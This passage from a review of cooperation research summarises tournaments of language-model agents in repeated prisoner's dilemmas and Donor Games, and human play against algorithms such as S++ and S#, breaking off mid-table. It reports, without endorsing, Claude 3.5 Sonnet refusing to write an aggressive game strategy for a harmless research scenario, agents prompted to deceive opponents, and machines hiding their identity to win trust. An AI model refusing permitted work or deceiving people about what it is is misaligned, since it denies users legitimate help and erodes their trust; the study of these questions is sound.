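The result is much clearer when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. The continuation probability was then only 0.25, well below the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium with these payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves, compared with 85% when the chance of ending was 10%. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose from 88% to 96%, and it was extinct by the third phase. Gemini didn't need much skill to win, because the ten classic strategies did not include always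 defect and Gemini filled that role. The only other survivor was suspicious tit for tat, which also opens with a defection. The result does show that changing one number in the prompt was enough to turn a mostly cooperative player into a defector.

In longer matches, the models differed mainly in how they responded to defection. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, both newer models almost always continued mutual cooperation. After cooperating with a defector, GPT-4o mini cooperated again 16% of the time and Gemini only 3%. Gemini's probabilities of cooperating after each outcome (p_CC = 0.99, p_CD = 0.03, p_DC = 0.20 and p_DD = 0.08) are close to the harsh rule that Harper and colleagues' search produced for players with a one-round memory. In the seventh tournament, Claude 3 Haiku's p_CD was 0.63, far above the one-third limit for generous tit for tat, so an opponent could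 have gained by occasionally defecting against it. Haiku survived in a field where the other language models cooperated in over 90% of their moves.

The models wrote nearly 32,000 rationales. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them, and the two agreed on about 85% of the labels. About 95% of Gemini's rationales mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 76% of OpenAI's. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drove the models' decisions. It may have, but the classified rationales show only that certain reasons and certain moves occurred together. One could test the claim by removing or changing the rationale and seeing whether the move changes. The change in Gemini's play when the chance of the match ending rose is better evidence, because the experimenters controlled that chance.

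GPT-4o mini's rationales help explain why it failed. In one, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end but cooperated anyway because this "could foster trust" in later rounds. This looks more like a poor forecast than concern for the partner.

### The Donor Game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that combined the two designs. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy and then consulted it before every decision. In the paper's Donor Game, agents start with 10 units of a resource, and a donor can give any amount to a recipient, who receives twice as much. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. Cooperation depends instead on reputation, because donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that round's recipient had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

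Vallinder and Hughes set up populations of 12 agents, all running on the same model. After 12 rounds, the six richest survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times per model. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o.

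Only three of Claude's five populations became cooperative. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in those three populations, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of generosity at the start to become cooperative. Such a threshold would resemble the invasion thresholds for tit for tat, but five runs are too few to locate it.

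Another version of the game let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's populations used this option in 0.06% of encounters and became richer, while Gemini's used it in 14% and became much poorer.

Claude's improvement may come mainly from how it rewrites strategies rather than from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

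Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an arithmetic experiment with a control for selection. Twenty agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed only in their prompts, and rewritten versions of successful prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, which removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This second rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was about half as large as the first. Without such a control, researchers running a Donor Game experiment could easily mistake the effects of a model's rewriting habits for the effects of selection.

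### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, developed the second design. They point to earlier evidence that language models play poorly when they choose one move at a time, sometimes failing to notice that an opponent is copying them. A written strategy also lets people inspect and test an agent before they use it. The method has four steps:

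1. A model receives a description of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and writes a strategy in ordinary language. The prompt asks for one of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The model writes 25 strategies for each.
2. A language model turns each strategy into code.
3. The programs play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In the noisy version, each player's move has a 10% chance of being reversed.
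4. Twelve agents go through a Moran process. Each agent has an attitude and draws one of its 25 strategies at random for every match. The process stops when all 12 have the same attitude.

Selection therefore acts on attitudes rather than individual strategies, and it can't improve any of the programs. There is no mutation, so an attitude that dies out never returns.

Willis and colleagues also varied the prompt style. The default prompt described the game directly. In a second style, "Refine", they asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. In a third, "Prose", they presented the dilemma as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then asked the model to adapt its plan to the game.

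The original experiment used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated it with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised the number of Moran runs per condition from 100 to 500. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reported the newest of these tournaments, which tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

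### Starting shares and noise

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the agents. Aggressive agents would win a third of the runs that start with four agents of each attitude, and two thirds of those that start with eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. The table compares these figures with the share of runs that aggressive agents won. Each cell gives the average over all models and prompt styles, with the range in brackets.

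| Starting population | Noise | Expected by chance | 2025 study | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | None | 33% | 13% (4–19) | 13% (2–27) | 13% (1–23) |
| Balanced | 10% | 33% | 23% (15–37) | 29% (14–40) | 35% (25–44) |
| Aggressive majority | None | 67% | 46% (35–66) | 42% (12–65) | 42% (17–70) |
| Aggressive majority | 10% | 67% | 57% (41–63) | 65% (52–77) | 68% (55–80) |

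In balanced populations without noise, aggressive agents did badly in all three studies. Even when they started with a majority, they usually won less often than expected by chance. With both noise and an aggressive majority, they won about as often as expected by chance in the two 2026 studies, so cooperation lost most of its advantage. In the May study, aggressive agents ended above their starting share of 67% in three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style.

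How often cooperative agents beat neutral ones is less informative, because models mostly wrote similar strategies for the two attitudes. These strategies cooperated first and then played roughly like tit for tat. In the May study, the cooperative attitude was the most common winner for 10 of the 12 combinations, but it nearly tied with the neutral attitude in several of them.

The payoffs in the 2025 study show why the starting population matters. With the default prompt and no noise, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned these average payoffs per round.

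| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

In a balanced population, an aggressive agent averages 2.08 and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive agents out of 12, all three attitudes average 1.94, so selection favors none of them. Aggressive agents won 66% of these runs, almost exactly their starting share. Tit for tat and defection also score equally when tit for tat is at its invasion threshold.

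Noise also brings payoffs closer together, but it does so by repeatedly disrupting cooperation. With 10% noise, at least one player's move goes wrong in 19% of rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refined strategies, when two thirds of the agents were aggressive, cooperative agents earned 16% more than aggressive ones without noise and only 1% more with it. The aggressive agents' share of victories rose from 50% to 60%, because they still earned slightly less than the other agents but the difference was too small to offset their greater numbers.

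Another reason, Willis and colleagues suggest, is that noise can hide aggression. A player who breaks off mutual cooperation in a noiseless match must have done so deliberately, but in a noisy match it may have been an accident, so the partner has less reason to retaliate and an aggressor can get away with more. This probably contributes, though in nearly every noisy pairing the aggressive strategies still earned no more than the others would have in their place.

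The models had an advantage over Axelrod's entrants because they wrote separate strategies for the noisy game. But a 10% noise level is a severe test, twice the highest level in the large program tournaments described earlier. Group size may also matter. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), imitating high earners led larger groups to selfish outcomes with low overall payoffs.

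### Why refining a strategy helps aggressive agents

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies usually made the aggressive ones more successful. In the May study, when tournaments started with an aggressive majority and had no noise, rewriting raised the aggressive strategies' share of victories for all four models: from 12% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 24% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36% to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 22% to 28% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

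The refined strategies do better because they cooperate more. An unrefined aggressive strategy defects, provokes retaliation and spends the rest of the match in mutual defection, while a refined one avoids much of this loss. With the default prompt, two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents averaged 1.00 a round against each other, which is the payoff for constant mutual defection. After refinement, the average was 2.43. The gap between the cooperation rates of the model's cooperative and aggressive strategies also fell, from 56 percentage points to 16.

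Cooperative agents also earn more against milder aggressors, but their relative advantage shrinks. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive, Claude's cooperative agents earned 66% more than the aggressive ones before refinement and 11% more afterwards. Selection against aggression was therefore much weaker, and chance had more influence on the result.

Willis and colleagues warn that refinement could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more viable. That is a reasonable concern for someone deciding whether to use such an agent, but the refined strategies behave very differently from the original ones, even though both are called "aggressive". A population of Claude's refined aggressive strategies earns more than twice as much as a population of its original ones, so the group loses much less if the refined ones take over.

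Refinement can even make a takeover by aggressors less likely. With ChatGPT-4o, it raised an aggressor's payoff against another aggressor from 1.81 to 2.20, but it raised a cooperative agent's payoff against an aggressor more, from 1.55 to 2.53. After refinement, cooperative agents did better than aggressors against every type of opponent. When aggressors started in the majority, their share of victories fell from 66% to 49%, although in balanced populations it rose from 14% to 19%.

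### Differences between providers

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the models' playing styles as "strategic fingerprints" and call Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative. The Google model cooperated less than the OpenAI model in all seven of their tournaments, but how the companies rank on cooperation changes from one study to another. GPT-4o was the least successful at building cooperation in the Donor Game, while GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of aggressive victories in May 2026.

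*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares models more broadly, but without evolutionary selection. Affonso had 25 models choose moves in 38 games, against one another and against fixed strategies. Cooperation rates in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also shifted a lot between generations of the same company's models. Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

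The cooperation rate of OpenAI's models appeared to fall from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of this fall is probably due to model size, because the Nano models are smaller than the Minis. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 39% of the time and GPT-4.1 Nano 15%, although they belong to the same generation. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell from 50% to 6%, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Knowing which company made a model is therefore not enough to predict reliably how it will play.

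In the strategy-writing studies, the two Google models also differed from each other. With the default prompt, balanced populations and no noise, aggressive agents won 14% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% with each of the other three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies were unusually mild, cooperating in 63% of rounds against cooperative opponents.

Prompt style seems to matter at least as much as the provider, which Zúñiga Bolívar concluded in May was the strongest correlate of the outcome. In runs without noise that started with an aggressive majority, aggressive agents won 24% of the time with the default prompt and 51% with each of the other two, averaged over the four models. Averaged over prompt styles, their win rate ranged from 32% to 53% across models.

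Another problem with the May comparison was that each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so a difference between companies could come from programming ability. Willis and colleagues had avoided this by using ChatGPT-4o to write all the code, and the August study again used one model for all the code, GPT-5.4 Mini. The Chinese models still differed. In balanced, noiseless populations with the default prompt, aggressive agents won 9% of runs with DeepSeek, 8% with GLM, 2% with Kimi and 1% with Qwen. The average was 5%, the same as for the four American models in May, so the variation was among models from the same country rather than between the two countries.

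When a second model converted about a tenth of the strategies again, the aggressive share changed by no more than 4 points. This is a fairly weak test, since nine tenths of the code stayed the same, but it still changed whether cooperative or neutral agents won most often in five of the 12 combinations.

Both studies by Zúñiga Bolívar report statistically significant differences between models, based on 500 Moran runs per condition. All those runs draw on the same 75 strategies. The runs accurately measure how those strategies evolve, but a model might write different ones if asked again. Each population also contained strategies from only one model, so the results can't show whether one company's agents would displace another's. Payne and Alloui-Cros put rival companies' models in the same population, but they ran each tournament only once.

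### Training, textbook knowledge or the prompt

Willis and colleagues suggest that models cooperate because of fine-tuning, the later stage of training when developers adjust a model's answers to fit human values. As evidence, they note that neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as cooperative ones. Affonso gave all models the same prompts, so the large differences in cooperation must come from how companies built and trained the models, but this doesn't show which part of training matters. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would help to answer that question. Neither Willis and colleagues nor Zúñiga Bolívar made that comparison.

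Another direct sign that fine-tuning plays a role is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the scenario to commercial engineering, which also shows how much the wording matters.

Knowledge of the literature could produce the same neutral strategies, because tit for tat is the standard textbook answer to this game. Over 1,000 rounds, tit for tat should average 0.999 points per round against a permanent defector, and the defector should average 1.004. Qwen3-Max's cooperative and aggressive strategies, for example, earned exactly these averages against each other, and all 25 strategies of each attitude cooperated at the same rate. Willis and colleagues found that models recognised the structure of the problem and used familiar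 strategies even with the Prose prompt, which avoids the language of game theory.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation doesn't explain the models' play, because random match lengths and new opponents meant that the models couldn't simply look up the right move. However, a model can apply a memorised rule to a match it has never seen, and "defect if the game will probably end soon" is a textbook rule, like tit for tat.

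Models can also predict a program's behaviour from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%. The model was evidently doing more than recognising names, though it may still have recognised the logic of famous strategies.

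In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing. Some copies were prompted to use deception where it would help. These agents did not earn much more than their opponents, so instructing a model to exploit others does not guarantee that it will succeed.

The prompt strongly influences the results in both designs. In the strategy-writing studies, it tells the model which attitude to adopt, such as cooperative or aggressive, so the results show how well the model writes each kind of strategy, not which kind it would choose. When models choose each move, small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how they play. For this reason, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent play.

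GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated less in Affonso's experiment than in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 50% of its moves in Affonso's experiment and 87% to 96% in the tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 29% and 77% to 93%, respectively, leaving out the tournament with very short matches. Affonso gave the moves neutral names such as "Option J" and told the models that there would be ten rounds. The opponents were also different, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the wording.

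A known last round helps to distinguish motives, because cooperating in it can bring no future return. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, which would make its cooperation proximate prosocial behaviour, but acknowledges that Claude may not have applied the reasoning that leads to defection.

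Whatever the motive for cooperating in the last round, selection would work against it in this game. Suppose one type always cooperates with a partner that has cooperated so far, and another does the same but defects in the tenth and last round. Two players of the first type earn 30 points each. When the two types meet, the last-round defector earns 32 and its partner earns 27. Two last-round defectors earn 28 each. The last-round defector does better against either opponent, so it would take over, and everyone would then earn 28 points instead of 30.

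## Human opponents

A strategy that wins among programs may do badly with people. A match between people usually lasts dozens of rounds, too few for an algorithm that needs thousands to learn. Many people also care about fairness, and some treat a partner differently once they know it is a machine.

### S++ against people

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) tested S++, the most successful learning algorithm in the large comparison described earlier, in matches of 50 to 57 rounds. The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four games against other people, S++ and an older reinforcement learner, without knowing which they were facing. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and two games with three moves per player.

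S++ earned about as much against people as people did. In all four games, S++ earned more against a copy of itself than people earned against S++. It would therefore have been at no great disadvantage while rare in a population of people, and at an advantage once it was common. The older learner did worse than both S++ and people.

However, Crandall and colleagues reported in 2018 that S++ and people reached mutual cooperation in less than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. This trial closely resembles the 2014 trial and may be the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

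One likely reason is lack of time. In Chicken, even two copies of S++ sometimes needed more than 50 rounds to stop bullying each other and settle on the fair outcome. A person may have given up on cooperation by then.

### S# and cheap talk

Crandall and colleagues then let the players communicate through cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. Their new algorithm, S#, is S++ with the ability to send and answer messages. At the start of each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list, and neither sees the other's until both have sent theirs. S# uses messages in two ways:

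- **Speaking.** Each of its ready-made strategies, or experts, has rules that turn events in the match into messages, such as proposals, praise and threats. The expert that is currently choosing the moves also chooses the messages.
- **Listening.** S# compares its partner's latest proposal with its experts' plans. It chooses among the experts that fit the proposal and could also earn the payoff it aspires to. If there are none, it ignores the proposal.

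A partner therefore cannot talk S# into a deal that falls short of its current aspiration.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game against each other and S#. The screen hid the partner's identity. Without messages, cooperation was uncommon, whether people played each other or S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both cases. Because people benefited as much with each other as with S#, most of the improvement came from communication itself, which S# used about as well as a person. Participants rated its messages as no less useful than a person's, and many could not tell that it was a program, although it sent more threats and hateful messages, and less praise, than people did.

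Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, or a person paired with S#. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable number broke their promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S# if they had avoided both habits and otherwise played the same way.

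S# usually does what it says it will do because it was designed to, and the studies did not test whether selection would preserve this trait. Sending a message does not directly change the payoffs, so a variant that promised cooperation and then defected might score higher against trusting partners, if only for a few rounds. S# can at least punish a partner whose moves contradict that partner's messages.

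### Extortionate and generous programs

Extortionate strategies, which claim the larger share of any gain, do badly in evolving populations because they meet copies of themselves. An extortionate program that plays only people never meets a copy of itself, so in theory it should do very well.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes an experiment in which sixty first-year biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs. The instructions did not reveal that the partner was a program or how long the game would last. The game used Axelrod's payoffs, and each point was worth ten euro cents.

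| Program | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Program's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 0.69 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 0.86 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.36 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as they must in theory, but less than the generous programs. Against a fully cooperative person, the strongly extortionate program would have earned about €0.37 a round and the person €0.19. It actually earned about half as much. Its partners earned about €0.13 a round, compared with about €0.28 for people who faced the strongly generous program.

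McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed the data from the two strong programs. In the first three rounds, people cooperated about 31% of the time. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one, although full cooperation would have earned them the most with either program.

For every 10 percentage points less that people cooperated with the strongly extortionate program, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard withholding cooperation in this way as a form of costly punishment, with a ratio of harm to cost close to those in experiments where people can pay to fine each other.

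### Fairness, copying or bargaining

McAvoy and colleagues read the results as evidence against purely selfish learning, because in their simulations only FMTL learners held back from full cooperation with the extortionate program. Full cooperation gives both players the same payoff with the generous program but the most unequal payoffs with the extortionate one.

But people would produce much the same pattern if they just copied their partner's last move, without considering anybody's payoff. The strongly generous program cooperates after 36% of mutual defections, so it keeps restarting cooperation, and someone who copied it would reach full cooperation. The extortionate program never cooperates after mutual defection. A person has to cooperate alone first, which gives a 54% chance that the program will cooperate in the next round. Someone who only copied would never take that step, so both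 would defect permanently. The participants were fairly close to copying, since they cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Still, more than half said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions, which supports the fairness explanation.

One way to separate these explanations is to tell people that their partner is a machine, since they may care less about fairness towards it. McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference in cooperation then disappears. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that it disappears only if the game is also long. They had 256 students play against the same two strong programs, and varied both the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer.

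| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students did not know | Generous program earned more | Generous program earned more, by a wider margin |
| Students knew | No clear difference | Extortionate program earned more |

In the long game with disclosure, students cooperated 68% of the time with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one, a difference that could be due to chance. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the short game with disclosure, people still cooperated less with the extortionate program than with the generous one.

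If people had only been copying moves, knowing that they faced a computer probably would not have changed their play. The students evidently needed enough time to discover that cooperating earned them more, and a reason to accept an unequal deal. It is less clear that they accepted it because they were unconcerned about fairness. People who think they are playing another person may refuse a bad deal in the hope of getting a better one, but see less point in holding out against a computer. An experiment could separate fairness from bargaining by telling people that their human partner had committed to a fixed strategy.

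People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion worked only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, it made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people who behaved like extortioners earned more from the game than their partners but less than generous players. They earned more overall than generous players only with a €10 bonus that rewarded competitiveness.

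Power over partners can have the same effect as a bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not, while the extorted partners' average fell from 22.1 to 16.1 cents.

### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Disclosure made extortion more profitable in Wang and colleagues' long games, but it can hurt a program designed to establish cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people online for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds. Half played S++ and half played another person. Within each group, about half were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a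 program, and the rest were misinformed. This design separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with other people. Cooperation between people declined over the match, while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was, which was enough to cancel the advantage of S++. By the end, S++ correctly labeled as a bot was doing about as well as people correctly labeled as human, mainly because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

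The label had no clear effect on the first move. From the second round on, people were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot even if it had cooperated with them, so initial suspicion wasn't the only problem. The algorithm's own learning probably reduced cooperation further, because its aspiration level fell faster with people who knew it was a bot, and a lower aspiration makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

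Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to remedy this by telling 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants played much like those who knew about the bot but had not received the advice.

Hiding the machine's identity would restore the lost cooperation, but only by deceiving people. The researchers point out that a machine cannot ask each partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree to such a policy in advance. They might reasonably refuse, since the experiment measured cooperation in one game and not the wider effects of being unable to trust that a partner is human.

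### Exploiting cooperative machines

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they feel less bad about taking advantage of them. Repeated games make it hard to tell which, since a player may also be thinking about later rounds. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) therefore used one-shot games and told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

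In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. A second player who takes the 100 points already knows that the first player has cooperated, so fear of defection cannot explain the choice.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
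|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected similar levels of cooperation from people and AI agents in all four games. In the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, their own cooperation rates with people and AI agents did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This counts against the idea that people simply want to beat machines, because defecting against a cooperative partner would have put them ahead of that partner while lowering their own payoff.

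Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner could take a risk for the participant's benefit with nothing extra to gain. Of the participants who received this help, 43% repaid a person and 22% repaid an AI agent. Those who took advantage of the AI agent reported less guilt.

A review of more than 90 experiments, cited in *The art of compensation* (2024), found that people tend to behave more selfishly towards computer players and try to exploit them. Some of this may be reasonable, since a program does not suffer when it loses points, and taking points from it may hurt nobody. But in a replication of the Trust game, people still exploited the agent even though it earned money for an institution.

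The tendency is not universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

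The Trust game gives good evidence that Japan and the United States differed, but the prisoner's dilemma alone gives only weak evidence. The results also don't rule out a small tendency to exploit AI agents in Japan. The Japanese data are from summer 2021 and the American data are older, so both predate the widespread use of AI chatbots, and attitudes may have changed in either country.

People who know they are playing against a program may cooperate little with it, even if it is designed to cooperate. In a repeated game, the program can protect itself by withdrawing cooperation from anyone who takes advantage of it, which it can't do in a single encounter.

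### People and algorithms under the same conditions

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learners in 12 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which differed in the reward R and the continuation probability w. People and algorithms did not play each other. With the standard learning settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

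The gap was widest at w = 0.75 with payoffs of T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. Training normally continued until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, so they had plenty of practice. But they had to learn cooperation from scratch by trial and error with a partner doing the same, while people have a lifetime of experience and can guess what a partner is trying to do.

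The result depends partly on how the algorithms learn. When the algorithms explored much more during training, they cooperated more than people at w = 0.95 with the two higher values of R. The difference was 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on how many rounds the algorithms remembered. Where cooperation was riskier, the extra exploration did not help, and people still cooperated much more than the algorithms.

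People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the four versions most favourable to cooperation, tit for tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The algorithms often learned win-stay, lose-shift, which Kasberger and colleagues did not find among people. Many learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so two players using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But when the algorithms trained with changing partners in larger groups, this rule disappeared and grim trigger became their main cooperative strategy.

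This difference could end cooperation between a program and a person. If a program that plays win-stay, lose-shift defects once by accident against a person who plays grim trigger, the person never cooperates again, and the program then does as badly as it would against a permanent defector.

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, did pair people with algorithms, to test a theory about when players will cooperate. The equilibrium threshold given earlier, (T − R)/(T − P), ignores how much a player loses by cooperating alone. Their stricter threshold takes that loss into account:

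w* = (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is the better choice when w is above w*, and always defecting is better when w is below it. With Axelrod's payoffs, w* is 0.6 and the equilibrium threshold is 0.5. In the version of the game where Kasberger and colleagues' algorithms almost never cooperated at w = 0.75, w* is about 0.61, so cooperation was worth the risk by this standard.

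Blonski and colleagues recruited 1,847 people online and used payoffs of T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which give w* = 0.58. The partner was another person, a program that imitated recorded human play, or a reinforcement learner trained to earn as much as possible against that program. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a match, excluding the first three of their ten matches.

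| Partner | w = 0.4 | w = 0.55 | w = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Program imitating people | 26% | 31% | 65% |
| Payoff-maximising program | 10% | 8% | 57% |

The payoff-maximising program followed the theory exactly, never opening with cooperation below the threshold and always doing so above it. People playing each other were much less consistent, and nearly half opened with cooperation even below the threshold. They came closest to the theory when they played the payoff-maximising program.

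The label alone can lower a program's earnings. The imitator played much as people did, but earned 19% less than people earned with each other at w = 0.4, 23% less at w = 0.55 and 9% less at w = 0.85. The payoff-maximising program had a similar problem at w = 0.85, where it opened every match with cooperation but averaged only 56 points a round while its human partners averaged 87. Unlike the imitator it had trained against, real people did not treat it as a person.

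Blonski and colleagues also consider what would happen if people could hand their decisions to the payoff-maximising program and the more successful option spread. At w = 0.85, people did better by deciding for themselves, whether their partner was a person or the program. At w = 0.4, the outcome depends on how common each option is. Against a person, another person averages 57 points and the program averages 47. Against the program, a person averages 37 and a second program gets 40, because both programs always defect. On these figures, the program takes over only if less than about 23% of the population decide for themselves.

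People resist the program at w = 0.4 largely because they know what it is. If they had cooperated in the first round 41% of the time, as they did with each other, a program that always defects would have averaged at least 60 points by a rough calculation. People earned 57 points with each other, so the program could have spread from a few copies, at least until people learned to expect defection.

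## When cooperators cannot single out exploiters

The cooperative strategies that survive selection treat exploiters differently from cooperators. Tit for tat withholds help from defectors, an FMTL learner with enough learning steps cuts back its help to a partner that only takes, and the Bayesian Reciprocator stops valuing partners it believes are selfish. All of them need information about the partner and a way to withhold help from that partner alone. Strangers who meet only once have no shared history to learn from. In a large group, a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else.

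### How well altruists must judge strangers

Suppose players meet at random and play the donation game once, with b = 3 and c = 1. Altruists help anyone they take for an altruist, and they judge a partner's type correctly with probability q. Selfish players never help. If altruists make up a share x of the population, the average payoffs are

- altruist: 2qx − (1 − q)(1 − x)
- selfish player: 3(1 − q)x

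An altruist gains from other altruists who recognise it and loses 1 whenever it helps a selfish player by mistake. Selfish players earn payoffs only from these mistakes. Altruists earn more than selfish players if q > (1 + 2x)/(1 + 4x).

| Share of altruists | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
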